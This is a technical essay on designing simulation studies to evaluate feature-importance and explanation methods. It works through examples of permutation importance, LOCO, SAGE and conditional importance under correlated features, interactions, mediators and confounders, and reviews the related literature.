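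*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) tests whether importance scores from tabular foundation models are as accurate as those from boosted trees or a linear model. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take the labelled rows of a table as context and predict new rows without further training. The study covered 48 scenarios, combining two sample sizes (200 and 1,000), two numbers of features (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four functions. Six in ten features were irrelevant. The others were signals, partners that shared a signal's role in the function, or proxies that correlated with a signal but had no role of their own. The researchers shuffled the columns in each repetition so that a feature's position could not affect the results.

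Changing one factor can change another by accident. If the target is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and each feature has variance 1, the signal has variance $2 + 2\rho$. Raising the correlation $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 almost doubles that variance, from 2 to 3.8, and makes the problem easier in one respect. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid this by setting the noise separately in each scenario, so that the signal always has four times the variance of the noise.

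The study's design is fully factorial, so it includes every combination of the factors' levels and can reveal effects that appear only when factors combine. On average, the foundation models were about as good as boosted trees at picking out the features that add unique information. But with interactions only, 1,000 rows, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, the two foundation models had F1 scores of about 0.67 and 0.57, against 0.75 for the trees (a perfect score is 1). Changing one factor at a time from an easy starting point would not have revealed this gap.

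Full designs grow quickly as factors are added. A fractional factorial design runs only a balanced subset of the combinations. Suppose correlation, sample size and interactions each have a low and a high level. The researcher could run only the four of the eight combinations in which an odd number of factors are high. Each pair of factors would still appear once in every combination of levels, with half as many runs. But the effect of correlation could no longer be separated from the joint effect of sample size and interactions. Morris and colleagues suggest a smaller check for people who vary one factor at a time, which is to use the results to predict what will happen when two factors are both extreme, then run that scenario to test the prediction.

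### Null scenarios

A method that flags every feature as important will never miss one, so a study needs null scenarios, where there is nothing to find, to expose false positives. The simplest kind draws the target independently of all the features. If a method includes a significance test at the 5% level, it should flag about 5% of the features in this scenario. With 20 features and independent tests, it would flag at least one feature in 64% of datasets, so the researcher should state which of these rates the method is meant to control.

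The right null case depends on the ground truth. When the model is the ground truth, the null must be something the model certainly ignores, such as a feature with zero weight in a hand-built network. Training on pure noise doesn't guarantee this, because a flexible model will fit some of the noise, and an explanation that is true to the model should report that. Networks with random weights are a related control in studies of what neural networks have learned.

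A scenario can also be null for one target quantity but not for another. In one scenario in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's study, the target depended only on products of independent features, so no feature could predict anything by itself. They measured each feature's individual importance by training a model on that feature alone and comparing its error with that of a constant prediction. The absolute scores should have added up to zero, but as a multiple of the target's variance they added up to about 0.07 and 0.32 for the foundation models and between 1.7 and 6.5 for the boosted trees. The researchers had chosen the number of trees for the full set of features and reused it for the single-feature models, which probably overfitted. They acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap, so the null scenario seems to have exposed a weakness in the procedure as well as in the models.

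### Target quantities and methods

Estimand is the statisticians' word for a target quantity. Global importance has several, just as Shapley values have several versions. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the target is $ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A third feature $Q$ has correlation $\rho$ with $Z$ and no role in the function. Let the value of a set of features be the variance in the target that the best possible predictor could explain with them. With $\rho = 0.9$, the three common definitions give:

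| Feature | Value alone | Value lost if removed | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| $Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

In the middle column, removing $Z$ reduces performance only a little because $Q$ can largely replace it. $Q$ gets a Shapley share because it helps whenever $W$ is available and $Z$ is not. A study should score LOCO against the middle column. It should score SAGE, which divides a model's predictive performance among the features by Shapley's formula, against the last column.

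Even with the right column, an error can have two causes. Write $\psi$ for the importance in the process, $\phi$ for the importance implied by the fitted model or models, and $\hat\phi$ for the number that the software returns. Then

$$\psi - \hat\phi = (\psi - \phi) + (\phi - \hat\phi).$$

The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the error in estimating importance from that model. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen report only the total, which suits their question about models. A researcher studying explanation methods needs the second error separately, and can approximate $\phi$ by running the explanation method on the same fitted model with a very large fresh sample.

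Morris and colleagues advise including methods that are serious contenders and leaving out any that estimate a different quantity. It also helps to include a baseline that assigns scores at random, and a method whose correct result the researcher can work out beforehand. If this method scores badly, the study's code is probably wrong.

Morris and colleagues also warn researchers to separate the information available in a simulation from what an analyst would know. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave SAGE the true distribution of the features, and when they tested which features each method picked out, they specified how many it should pick. An analyst with real data has neither piece of information, so the methods might do worse in practice.

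### Running the study

van Kesteren (2025), in *Tidy simulation*, recommends splitting the program into four parts: a table listing every run, a function that generates data, a function that analyses them and a table of results. For explanation methods, the procedure looks like this:

```
for each function, correlation and sample size:
    for repetition 1 to R:
        draw training data and test data
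        for each class of model:
            train the model
            record its test error and the lowest possible error
            for each explanation method:
                compute the explanation
                compare it with the right answer
                save the scores, or the reason for failure
for each scenario and explanation method:
    average each score over the repetitions
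    compute the Monte Carlo error of the average
```

If the ground truth is the data-generating process, the researcher computes the right answer once for each combination of function and correlation, rather than again for every trained model, as is necessary when the ground truth is the fitted model. When no formula gives the answer, Morris and colleagues estimate it from a simulated dataset large enough to make the error negligible.

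They also advise generating one large dataset, checking that it has the intended properties, and trying a few repetitions before running them all. Because each row of van Kesteren's table is independent, the researcher can run the first five repetitions of every scenario and look at the results before running the rest.

The results of such a study vary for three reasons: each repetition draws new data, training involves chance (in a neural network's starting weights, for example), and many explanation methods, including LIME and most SHAP software, draw random samples as well. Suppose a study draws $R$ datasets, trains $T$ models on each, and explains each model $K$ times. If $\sigma_D^2$, $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances that the three sources add to a score, the variance of the average is

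$$\frac{\sigma_D^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{RT} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RTK}.$$

If the variances are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, training 100 models on a single dataset and explaining each once gives a standard error of 0.20, because using more models doesn't reduce the first term. Training one model on each of 100 datasets requires the same number of fits and gives a standard error of 0.024. Extra training runs and explanations on the same data still help show which source of variance matters most. If $\sigma_E^2$ is large, for instance, the user can reduce it by letting the software draw more samples.

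Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave the data, each model and each explanation method separate streams of random numbers to keep the sources of random variation separate. Adding a method then leaves the other methods' results unchanged. Morris and colleagues warn that some software resets the random seed internally. If an explanation program did this, repeated runs on one model would give identical results and hide the sampling error.

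A study also has to account for failed runs, in which a method crashes or returns a result that cannot be scored. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, point out that dropping one method's failed runs makes that method look better than it is if it fails on the hardest datasets. In the interaction-only scenarios of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the rank score for LOCO with the linear model was undefined in 288 of 600 evaluations, probably because the linear model had dropped every feature, so all the LOCO scores were zero and there was no ranking to compare. The published average covers only the other 312 evaluations, so it leaves out what were arguably the model's worst failures.

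### How many repetitions

Running the same study again with different random numbers would give slightly different results. Monte Carlo error is the size of this variation, expressed as a standard error. If a method succeeds in a proportion $p$ of $R$ repetitions, the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{R}}.$$

Suppose a method ranks the truly most important feature first in 90% of repetitions. With 900 repetitions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/900} = 0.01$, so the estimated rate would usually be between 88% and 92%. With four repetitions, the standard error is 0.15. The estimate could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and it would be 100% about two times in three. A much worse method, with a true rate of 70%, would also get four out of four about a quarter of the time.

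For an average score, such as a rank correlation, the error is the standard deviation across repetitions divided by $\sqrt{R}$. Halving it takes four times as many repetitions in every scenario in the grid. Four correlations, three sample sizes, three functions and four models make 144 scenarios. At 900 repetitions each, that is 129,600 model fits, or 36 hours at one second per fit. LOCO trains another model for each feature it removes, so with ten features the total rises to about 1.4 million fits and more than 16 days.

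Applying every method to the same datasets can reduce the number of datasets needed to compare them. Suppose method A is right 90% of the time and method B 85%. If each method is tested on its own 900 datasets, the standard error of the difference is about 0.016. If both are tested on the same 900, and A is right whenever B is, the standard error falls to about 0.007.

Researchers can also use a pilot to choose $R$. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a preregistered simulation of models that predict patients' risk, chose 500 repetitions for the established methods and 150 or 200 for the foundation models, based on the variances in its pilot. The researchers kept every dataset they drew, including any in which no patient had the event.

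Yasenov and Adams-Cohen were limited to 50 repetitions per scenario. In a typical scenario, the Monte Carlo error of the rank correlation was 0.003 for LOCO and 0.026 for SAGE. The largest error was 0.13. They caution that 50 repetitions are too few to settle every small difference. The error bars in their main figures show how much the results vary between scenarios, not Monte Carlo error.

### Scoring against the right answer

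Bias is the average of the estimated scores minus the true score:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\hat\phi_r - \phi.$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so a method can have no bias and still be far off every time. The root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, does not have this problem. Both measures require the explanation to be on the same scale as the truth.

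Many users care only about the order of the features. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the explanation puts all $p$ features in the true order and −1 if it reverses them. Without ties, it equals

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s true and estimated ranks. With four features, swapping the top two gives 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two, although the mistake at the top is usually more serious. Irrelevant features cause another difficulty because their true scores are all tied at zero. If they are numerous, the correlation mainly measures whether they end up near the bottom as a group. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave them out of this score for that reason.

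When a method flags features instead of scoring them, the true positive rate is the share of relevant features it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of irrelevant features it flags. Even a method with a low false positive rate can flag many irrelevant features if they far outnumber the relevant ones. With 4 relevant and 46 irrelevant features, a method that finds all 4 and has a false positive rate of 10% will also flag 4.6 irrelevant ones on average, so more than half of the features it flags are irrelevant.

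Some methods report an interval around each score. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. Estimating coverage with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 1,900 repetitions. Good coverage does not guarantee a good estimate. In an example by Morris and colleagues, a survival model gave estimates that were off by about 10%, but its intervals still covered the truth 96% of the time because they were too wide. Coverage also depends on which sources of variation the interval includes. An interval that reflects only the sampling inside SHAP can cover the fitted model's true score but will often miss the true score for the process that generated the data.

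Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) test Shapley methods in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* by computing the exact Shapley values of each prediction and correlating them with the explanation. They can do this because they know the distribution of the features, but 20 features already require over a million subsets. The score is a Pearson correlation, so it ignores scale. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3, an explanation of 10, 20 and 30 gets a perfect score of 1.

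Scores also depend on which version of the Shapley value is used as the truth. In one experiment with correlated features, Liu and colleagues used observational Shapley values. SHAP scored 0.81, while SHAPR, a variant that accounts for the correlations, scored 0.93. Part of the gap arises because SHAP's software treats the features as independent, which brings its estimates closer to interventional Shapley values. Liu and colleagues' library also offers the interventional version, which would be the fairer test for SHAP.

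### What the proxy metrics measure

Simulation can also show when proxy metrics mislead. Liu and colleagues computed four common ones on their artificial data.

The faithfulness metric replaces one feature at a time with its expected value given the others and records the absolute change in the model's output. The score is the correlation between these changes and the attributions. Because the changes have no sign, correct negative attributions can lower the score. For example, if a model adds up three independent features with mean zero and the input is 3, −2 and 1, the correct Shapley values are also 3, −2 and 1. The absolute changes are 3, 2 and 1, so the correlation is only 0.40. Correlated features are also a problem, because replacing a feature that has a near-copy hardly changes the output.

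Monotonicity adds the features from most to least important and checks whether each one changes the expected output more than the next. Interactions between features can make correct scores fail this test. Suppose the model is $x_1x_2 + 0.2x_3$, the features are independent with mean zero, and each equals 1. The correct scores are 0.5 for each of the first two features and 0.2 for the third. Adding the features in that order changes the expected output by 0, then 1, then 0.2, so one of the two comparisons fails. Liu and colleagues' formula also counts the comparisons the opposite way from their verbal description. Anyone reusing the metric should first try it on a case with a known result.

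Infidelity changes several features at once by random amounts $I$ and asks whether the attributions $w$ predict the change in output. The usual formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top w - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big],$$

and lower is better. This formula treats an attribution as a slope. For a feature with weight 2, value 5 and average 3, the gradient of 2 predicts every change perfectly, while the correct SHAP score of 4 predicts twice the true change. A comparison of SHAP with gradients on this metric is therefore unfair unless someone first converts the SHAP scores to slopes.

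Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, deletes the highest-scored features from every example, trains a new model on what remains and measures the loss of accuracy. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), deleting the features that a faithful attribution scores highest should reduce accuracy much more than random deletion. Retraining avoids testing a model on altered inputs that look unlike its training data. But suppose the target equals $x_1$, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and the original model uses only $x_1$. A correct explanation scores $x_1$ highest, but when $x_1$ is deleted, the new model uses $x_2$ and accuracy doesn't change, so the explanation appears no better than a random one.

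When researchers first used remove-and-retrain on images, many popular methods did no better than random deletion. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the metric partly caused this result. Features with strongly negative scores are often informative because they count as evidence for another class. Deleting the highest-scoring features first leaves these negative ones in the image, where the new model can learn from them. In one test with integrated gradients, deleting the 90% of features with the largest absolute scores brought accuracy 6% below that of random deletion, as it should for a good explanation.

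Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scored features, delete the rest and retrain. In the example with the copy, the explanation naming $x_1$ would then pass, but an explanation naming $x_2$ would also pass, even though the model doesn't use $x_2$. They also reduce the computation about a hundredfold by retraining only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data and for a tenth of the time.

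The metrics can disagree sharply about the same explanations. These results from Liu and colleagues are for a small neural network trained on data with correlated features:

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Monotonicity | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.550 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.537 | 0.050 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.535 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.562 | 0.126 |
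| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.525 | 0.114 |

L2X, which trains a second model to choose the most informative features, beat both Shapley methods on infidelity, although its scores were unrelated to the exact Shapley values. BreakDown, which splits a prediction into parts by greedily choosing features, came last on the Shapley score and first on monotonicity. Liu and colleagues attribute its monotonicity result to the greedy procedure, which suits that metric.

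Its lead of 0.012 on monotonicity could easily be due to chance, however. Over ten trials, the standard deviations were 0.021 for breakDown and 0.025 for SHAPR, which gives the lead a standard error of about 0.010 if the trials are treated as independent. The gap of more than 1 on the Shapley score is too large to be due to chance.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that metrics based on altering the input measure correctness together with other properties, such as the explanation's compactness. A researcher who uses such a metric in a simulation should also report how the explanation scores against the known right answer, to show whether the metric can be trusted on that kind of data.

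### What published studies do

Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Ninety-three did not mention Monte Carlo error. They counted 87 studies as reporting a number of repetitions, usually 500 or 1,000. Only four of these justified the number, and one did so only by saying it was large. Of the 64 studies that set out to estimate a quantity, 13 never stated what it was. How often a method failed to produce a result was relevant in 85 studies, but only 12 of them reported it.

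Practice had not improved much when Siepe and colleagues reviewed 100 articles published in psychology journals in 2021 and 2022. Fifty-eight percent of the studies used a full factorial design. The median number of repetitions was 900, and 8% of the studies gave a reason for the number they chose. Seventy-seven percent did not report the uncertainty in their results, though the reviewers counted even a box plot as reporting it. Almost two-thirds did not make their code available.

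These reviews cover statistical methods, and their authors are experts in uncertainty, so the omissions are more surprising. Simulation results can also influence practice for a long time. Siepe and colleagues cite a simulation that was the basis for recommending at least ten events, such as deaths, for every variable in a logistic regression. Researchers have cited this rule more than 8,000 times, but researchers in a later study could not replicate the simulation.

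## Global feature importance on tabular data: correlation, interactions and noise

Global importance scores for tabular data are a good place to apply these rules, because anyone can work out the right answers by hand for simple data-generating processes. The software package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) computes the main scores and generates data to test them on. Its *Simulation Settings for Feature Importance Methods* sets out six such processes, each built around one difficulty. The developers also predicted what the methods would return in each case, and some were wrong.

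Besides permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE, the package computes conditional permutation importance, which Carolin Strobl and colleagues introduced in 2008. This method replaces each value of a feature with a new draw from the feature's distribution given all the other features, instead of shuffling the values. If the features are height and weight, a tall person receives a weight typical of tall people. Relative importance works the same way but conditions only on the features the user selects.

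Suppose the model equals the true function, the loss is squared error, and feature $X_j$ enters the function only as $\beta X_j$. The ideal scores are then

$$\text{permutation} = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j), \qquad \text{conditional} = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j}), \qquad \text{LOCO} = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j}),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})$ is the variance left in $X_j$ once the other features are known. The factor of 2 arises because permutation compares two separate draws of the feature, and the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that under squared error the conditional score is twice the LOCO score for any true function. The two methods therefore measure the same thing. LOCO needs a second model of the target, and the conditional method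 needs a model of the feature.

### Independent features and pure interactions

The baseline scenario has independent features, each with variance 1, and no interactions:

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + 0.5X_3 + \varepsilon.$$

Two more features are irrelevant. The ideal scores are 8, 2 and 0.5 for permutation importance, with or without conditioning, and 4, 1 and 0.25 for LOCO and SAGE. All the methods should therefore rank the features in the same order.

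xplainfi's developers trained random forests on 1,000 rows and computed permutation, conditional and relative importance. Averaged over the three methods, the relevant features scored 4.67, 1.35 and 0.32, which is the right order, and the irrelevant features were within 0.003 of zero. The developers describe the three sets of scores as nearly identical, but in their table the standard deviation between methods is 36 to 38% of the mean for each relevant feature. All three methods have the same target when features are independent, so something had gone wrong with at least one of them.

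The interaction scenario helps to find the cause. Its features are also independent, but two of them matter only in combination:

$$Y = 2X_1X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon.$$

Neither $X_1$ nor $X_2$ predicts anything alone, but permutation importance and its conditional version should both return 8, 8 and 2 for the three features. Shuffling $X_1$ scrambles the product $X_1X_2$, and when the features are independent, a conditional draw is the same as an ordinary one. The developers had first predicted that permutation importance would be close to zero for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and that the conditional version would be high. LOCO should return 4, 4 and 1, and SAGE, which splits the credit for the product, should return 2, 2 and 1. Only a score that uses each feature on its own should return zero for $X_1$ and $X_2$.

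| Feature | Ideal, both methods | Permutation, forest | Conditional, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 8 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| $X_2$ | 8 | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | 2.13 | 0.98 |

Permutation importance clearly detected the interaction, as the developers acknowledge in their commentary on the results. A later version of their scenario page still has a table listing a low predicted score.

The forest's permutation scores were also level across the three features, although $X_1$ and $X_2$ should score four times as much as $X_3$. The likely reason is that the forest learned the interaction poorly, in which case the scores may be accurate for that model. If a model captures the interaction at only a fraction $k$ of its true strength, the permutation score is $8k$, so a score of 2.2 suggests that the forest had learned a little over a quarter of it.

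The conditional scores have a different problem. They are about half the permutation scores for all three features, which would happen if the new draws were still correlated, at about 0.5, with the values they replaced. The draws came from an adversarial random forest, a model that learns the joint distribution of the features. When the same sampler conditioned only on $X_2$, the score for $X_1$ was 2.23, almost exactly the permutation score, so the problem seems to arise when it conditions on all the other features at once. The same fault would also explain the baseline, because halving one of three equal scores gives a standard deviation of about 35% of the mean.

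A larger study also found that random forests have trouble with interactions. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, simulated data from 12 functions, with 50,000 or 500,000 rows, and fitted forests, boosted trees and neural networks to ten datasets in each case. The forests predicted less well and sometimes missed true interactions, perhaps because tuning had left the trees too shallow. Boosted trees identified the important features better when the function had jumps, and neural networks did so when it was smooth.

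### Two correlated features, worked by hand

Now let the target be $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The target does not depend directly on $x_2$. Consider two models, $f = x_1$ and $f = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The second model's mean squared error is 0.05 higher. If the noise has variance 1, the errors are 1.00 and 1.05, and an analyst might not notice the difference.

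For the model $x_1$, shuffling $x_1$ replaces it with an unrelated value $\tilde x_1$, and the error rises by $\mathrm{Var}(x_1 - \tilde x_1) = 1 + 1 = 2$. Shuffling $x_2$ doesn't change the error, so the scores are 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

For the averaging model, the errors apart from the noise are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before shuffling:}\quad & \mathrm{Var}(0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 0.25 + 0.25 - 0.45 = 0.05\\
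\text{shuffling } x_1\text{:}\quad & \mathrm{Var}(x_1 - 0.5\tilde x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 - 0.9 = 0.60\\
\text{shuffling } x_2\text{:}\quad & \mathrm{Var}(0.5x_1 - 0.5\tilde x_2) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting 0.05 gives scores of 0.55 and 0.45.

For LOCO with ideal refitting, the best prediction without $x_1$ is $0.9x_2$, which adds an error of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Removing $x_2$ adds no error, so the scores are 0.19 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

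| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, model $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | How much this model relies on the feature |
| Permutation, averaging model | 0.55 | 0.45 | How much this model relies on the feature |
| Conditional permutation, model $x_1$ | 0.38 | 0 | How much the model gains from what only this feature reveals |
| Conditional permutation, averaging model | 0.19 | 0 | How much the model gains from what only this feature reveals |
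| LOCO, ideal refitting | 0.19 | 0 | How much accuracy anyone would lose without the feature |
| Best model using the feature alone | 1 | 0.81 | How well the feature predicts by itself |
| Conditional SAGE, ideal model | 0.595 | 0.405 | The feature's Shapley share of the explained variance |

All of these numbers are correct. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for the test that measures $x_2$ should look at LOCO, which shows that it can drop the test. An auditor checking whether a model uses $x_2$ needs permutation importance. Conditional importance would mislead the auditor, because it gives $x_2$ a score of zero in the averaging model even though half the weight is on $x_2$. This happens because $x_2$ adds no information about $y$ once $x_1$ is known, so redrawing $x_2$ conditional on $x_1$ leaves the average error unchanged.

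LOCO can give an important feature a low score because it is correlated with another. At a correlation of $\rho$, the LOCO score of $x_1$ is $1 - \rho^2$, which falls from 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.19 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99, although $y$ depends on $x_1$ in the same way throughout. Statisticians call this correlation distortion. If two features are copies of each other, both score zero, and someone who removed both because of their scores could lose the whole signal.

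### Correlated features in practice

The package's correlated scenario is similar:

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_3 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$ and $X_4$ is pure noise. With a random forest and 1,000 rows, the developers obtained these scores:

| Feature | Permutation, ideal | Permutation, forest | Conditional, ideal | Conditional, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 8 | 4.84 | 1.52 | 1.02 |
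| $X_2$ | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.01 |
| $X_3$ | 2 | 1.48 | 2 | 1.09 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

They attribute the 0.48 for $X_2$ to the method, arguing that shuffling $X_2$ destroys information about $X_1$. But $X_1$ itself is not shuffled, so $X_2$ can only get a positive score if the model uses it. A random forest does use it, because the algorithm chooses each split from a random subset of the features, which often excludes $X_1$. Boosted trees usually choose from all the features. When Burk and colleagues applied boosted trees to the same scenario with 5,000 rows and a correlation of 0.8, the permutation scores, measured as a loss of $R^2$, were 1.62 for $X_1$ and 0.001 for $X_2$. The ideal values are 1.59 and 0.

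For the ideal model, marginal (interventional) SAGE gives $X_2$ exactly 0, while conditional (observational) SAGE gives it 1.62 because $X_2$ is informative whenever $X_1$ is missing. The developers had initially expected the marginal version to credit $X_2$ and the conditional version to give it almost nothing. Conditional SAGE uses correlations to share credit among features, which is the opposite of conditional permutation, where holding the other features fixed removes shared credit.

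### Random forests and extrapolation

Much of this debate began with random forests and their built-in importance score, called impurity importance or mean decrease in impurity. It adds up how much each split on a feature reduces the spread of the target within the resulting groups. The algorithm computes these reductions anyway, so the score takes little extra computation. In 2007, Strobl and colleagues reported that such scores are biased towards features with many possible split points. A continuous measurement can have hundreds of split points, so it has more chances to look useful by luck than a yes-or-no answer, which has only one.

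Permutation importance avoids that bias, but when features are correlated, shuffling one of them forces the model to extrapolate. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, a 2021 paper by Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou, describes this problem. At a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 1 in about 2.5% of rows. Shuffling one of them raises this to 48%. The score then depends heavily on the model's predictions for combinations that were rare in its training data. A linear model applies the same formula everywhere, so the calculation by hand was unaffected, but a forest's predictions in an empty region depend on where its last nearby split happened to fall. Conditional permutation and LOCO both avoid the problem, but they require fitting at least one more model.

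Newer work shows that impurity importance can fail even when every feature is continuous. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, generated 1,000 rows from

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

with three more features that were noise. They trained random forests under three patterns of correlation and averaged the impurity scores over 1,000 runs. When the features were independent, or when every pair had a correlation of 0.8, the two signal features scored highest. When the researchers lowered only the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$, from 0.8 to 0.5, all three noise features overtook them.

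The covariances with the target explain why. In the uneven case, the covariance is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ for a signal feature and $0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6$ for a noise feature. Each noise feature is correlated with both signal features, which makes it a better single predictor than either of them. A tree's first split is based on one feature at a time, so it favours the noise features. With even correlation, the signal features have the higher covariance, 1.8 against 1.6. Choosing a noise feature in the uneven case is right if the goal is to find the best single predictor, but it would mislead a biologist looking for the genes behind a disease. LOCO with ideal refitting would assign zero importance to all three noise features.

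Fröhlich and colleagues propose reweighting the rows at each split so that the feature under consideration is no longer correlated with the others. In their simulations, this consistently improved the importance scores. Stronger reweighting leaves fewer effective rows to learn from, so the user trades some accuracy for better scores.

### Sharing credit between correlated features

Du and colleagues accept that LOCO is suitable for choosing features but argue that it is a poor guide to which measurements carry the signal. Their alternative, disentangled feature importance, first transforms the features into independent variables. It then measures the importance of each independent variable and passes it back to the original features, in proportion to how strongly each one responds to that variable. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ and standardised normal features with correlation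 matrix $\Sigma$, the score of feature $l$ is

$$\phi_l = \sum_j \big(\Sigma^{1/2}\big)_{jl}^2\,\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\beta\big)_j^2.$$

In the example worked by hand, this gives 0.595 and 0.405, the same as conditional SAGE. For any correlation $\rho$, both methods give $1 - \rho^2/2$ to $x_1$ and $\rho^2/2$ to $x_2$. The new method's advantage here is therefore that it needs less computation, since it doesn't fit a model for every subset of features.

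Du and colleagues compared disentangled importance with LOCO, two LOCO variants and Shapley values, using random forests on 100 datasets of 2,000 rows. In one simulation, the target was $5X_1$ plus noise, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.8. The explained variance is 25, of which the formulas attribute 9 to $X_1$ under LOCO and 17 under disentangled importance. The simulated scores for $X_1$ were at least 16 with disentangled importance, Shapley values and a decorrelated version of LOCO, while the ordinary LOCO score shrank as expected. Decorrelated LOCO assigned almost no importance to $X_2$.

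In another scenario, $X_1$ and $X_2$ interacted when $X_3$ was positive, and $X_4$ and $X_5$ interacted when $X_3$ was negative. Disentangled importance ranked the features as its theory predicts, but the scores were too low. The scores matched the theory when the researchers replaced the forest with the true function, so the forest caused the low scores.

These results are evidence that the method estimates its own target quantity well. They don't show that LOCO's scores are wrong, even though Du and colleagues write that LOCO "underestimates" importance in some scenarios. Disentangled importance would also be a bad basis for discarding features, because it gives two exact copies of a feature equal and possibly large scores even though one of them is redundant.

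### Mediators and confounders

The mediation scenario adds a causal chain. An exposure affects the target only through a mediator, as a diet might affect heart disease only through blood pressure:

$$M = 0.8E + 0.6D + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = 1.5M + 0.5D + \varepsilon.$$

Raising $E$ by one raises $Y$ by $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$, its total effect. Its direct effect is zero. The developers predict that permutation importance will show total effects and the conditional version direct effects. The ideal scores are different:

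| Feature | Permutation | Conditional | LOCO | Best model using the feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator $M$ | 4.9 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 3.44 |
| Direct cause $D$ | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.96 |
| Exposure $E$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |

The exposure has no permutation importance, because a model that includes the mediator doesn't need the exposure to predict the outcome. The last column reflects the total effect, since $1.44 = 1.2^2$, but only because nothing else in the scenario influences the exposure. The mediator has the largest coefficient, but its LOCO importance is only 0.20 because $E$ and $D$ together almost determine its value.

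In the scenario based on Ewald and colleagues' simulation, $X_3$ also affects the target only through another feature, $X_4$, so it predicts the target by itself but adds nothing once $X_4$ is known.

In the confounding scenario, a variable $H$ affects both a feature and the target:

$$X_1 = H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad P = H + \varepsilon_P, \qquad Y = H + X_1 + I + \varepsilon.$$

The analyst sees $X_1$, the proxy $P$ and the independent feature $I$, but not $H$. The best predictive model is then $1.44X_1 + 0.44P + I$. $X_1$ gets extra weight because it partly stands in for $H$, so its coefficient overstates its causal effect, which is 1.

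The developers ran an earlier version with a second confounded feature. Permutation importance for $X_1$ was 1.71, and relative importance given the proxy was 0.61. When they added $H$ to the model's inputs, the permutation score was 0.74 and the relative score given $H$ was 0.15. They interpret the lower scores as the true direct effects with the bias removed. But in the current scenario, the ideal model with $H$ available already has the correct coefficient of 1, and the permutation and relative scores for $X_1$ should still differ, at 2.5 and 0.5. The relative score is lower because $X_1$ varies less once $H$ is known. Neither score estimates the coefficient, and Burk and colleagues warn that importance does not imply a causal effect.

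The same run may also contain a software error. The conditional score for the proxy was exactly zero, which random draws from a fitted sampler would almost never produce. The conditional scores for $X_1$ and the other confounded feature were almost the same as their relative scores given the proxy, which the program had just computed with the same sampler. The program may have kept the setting from that earlier computation.

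### Noise features and significance tests

Burk and colleagues also demonstrated a LOCO test for random forests on the correlated scenario, with 5,000 rows. The pure-noise feature $X_4$ scored only 0.004, against 0.75 for $X_1$, but its p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-33}$ after correction for multiple tests.

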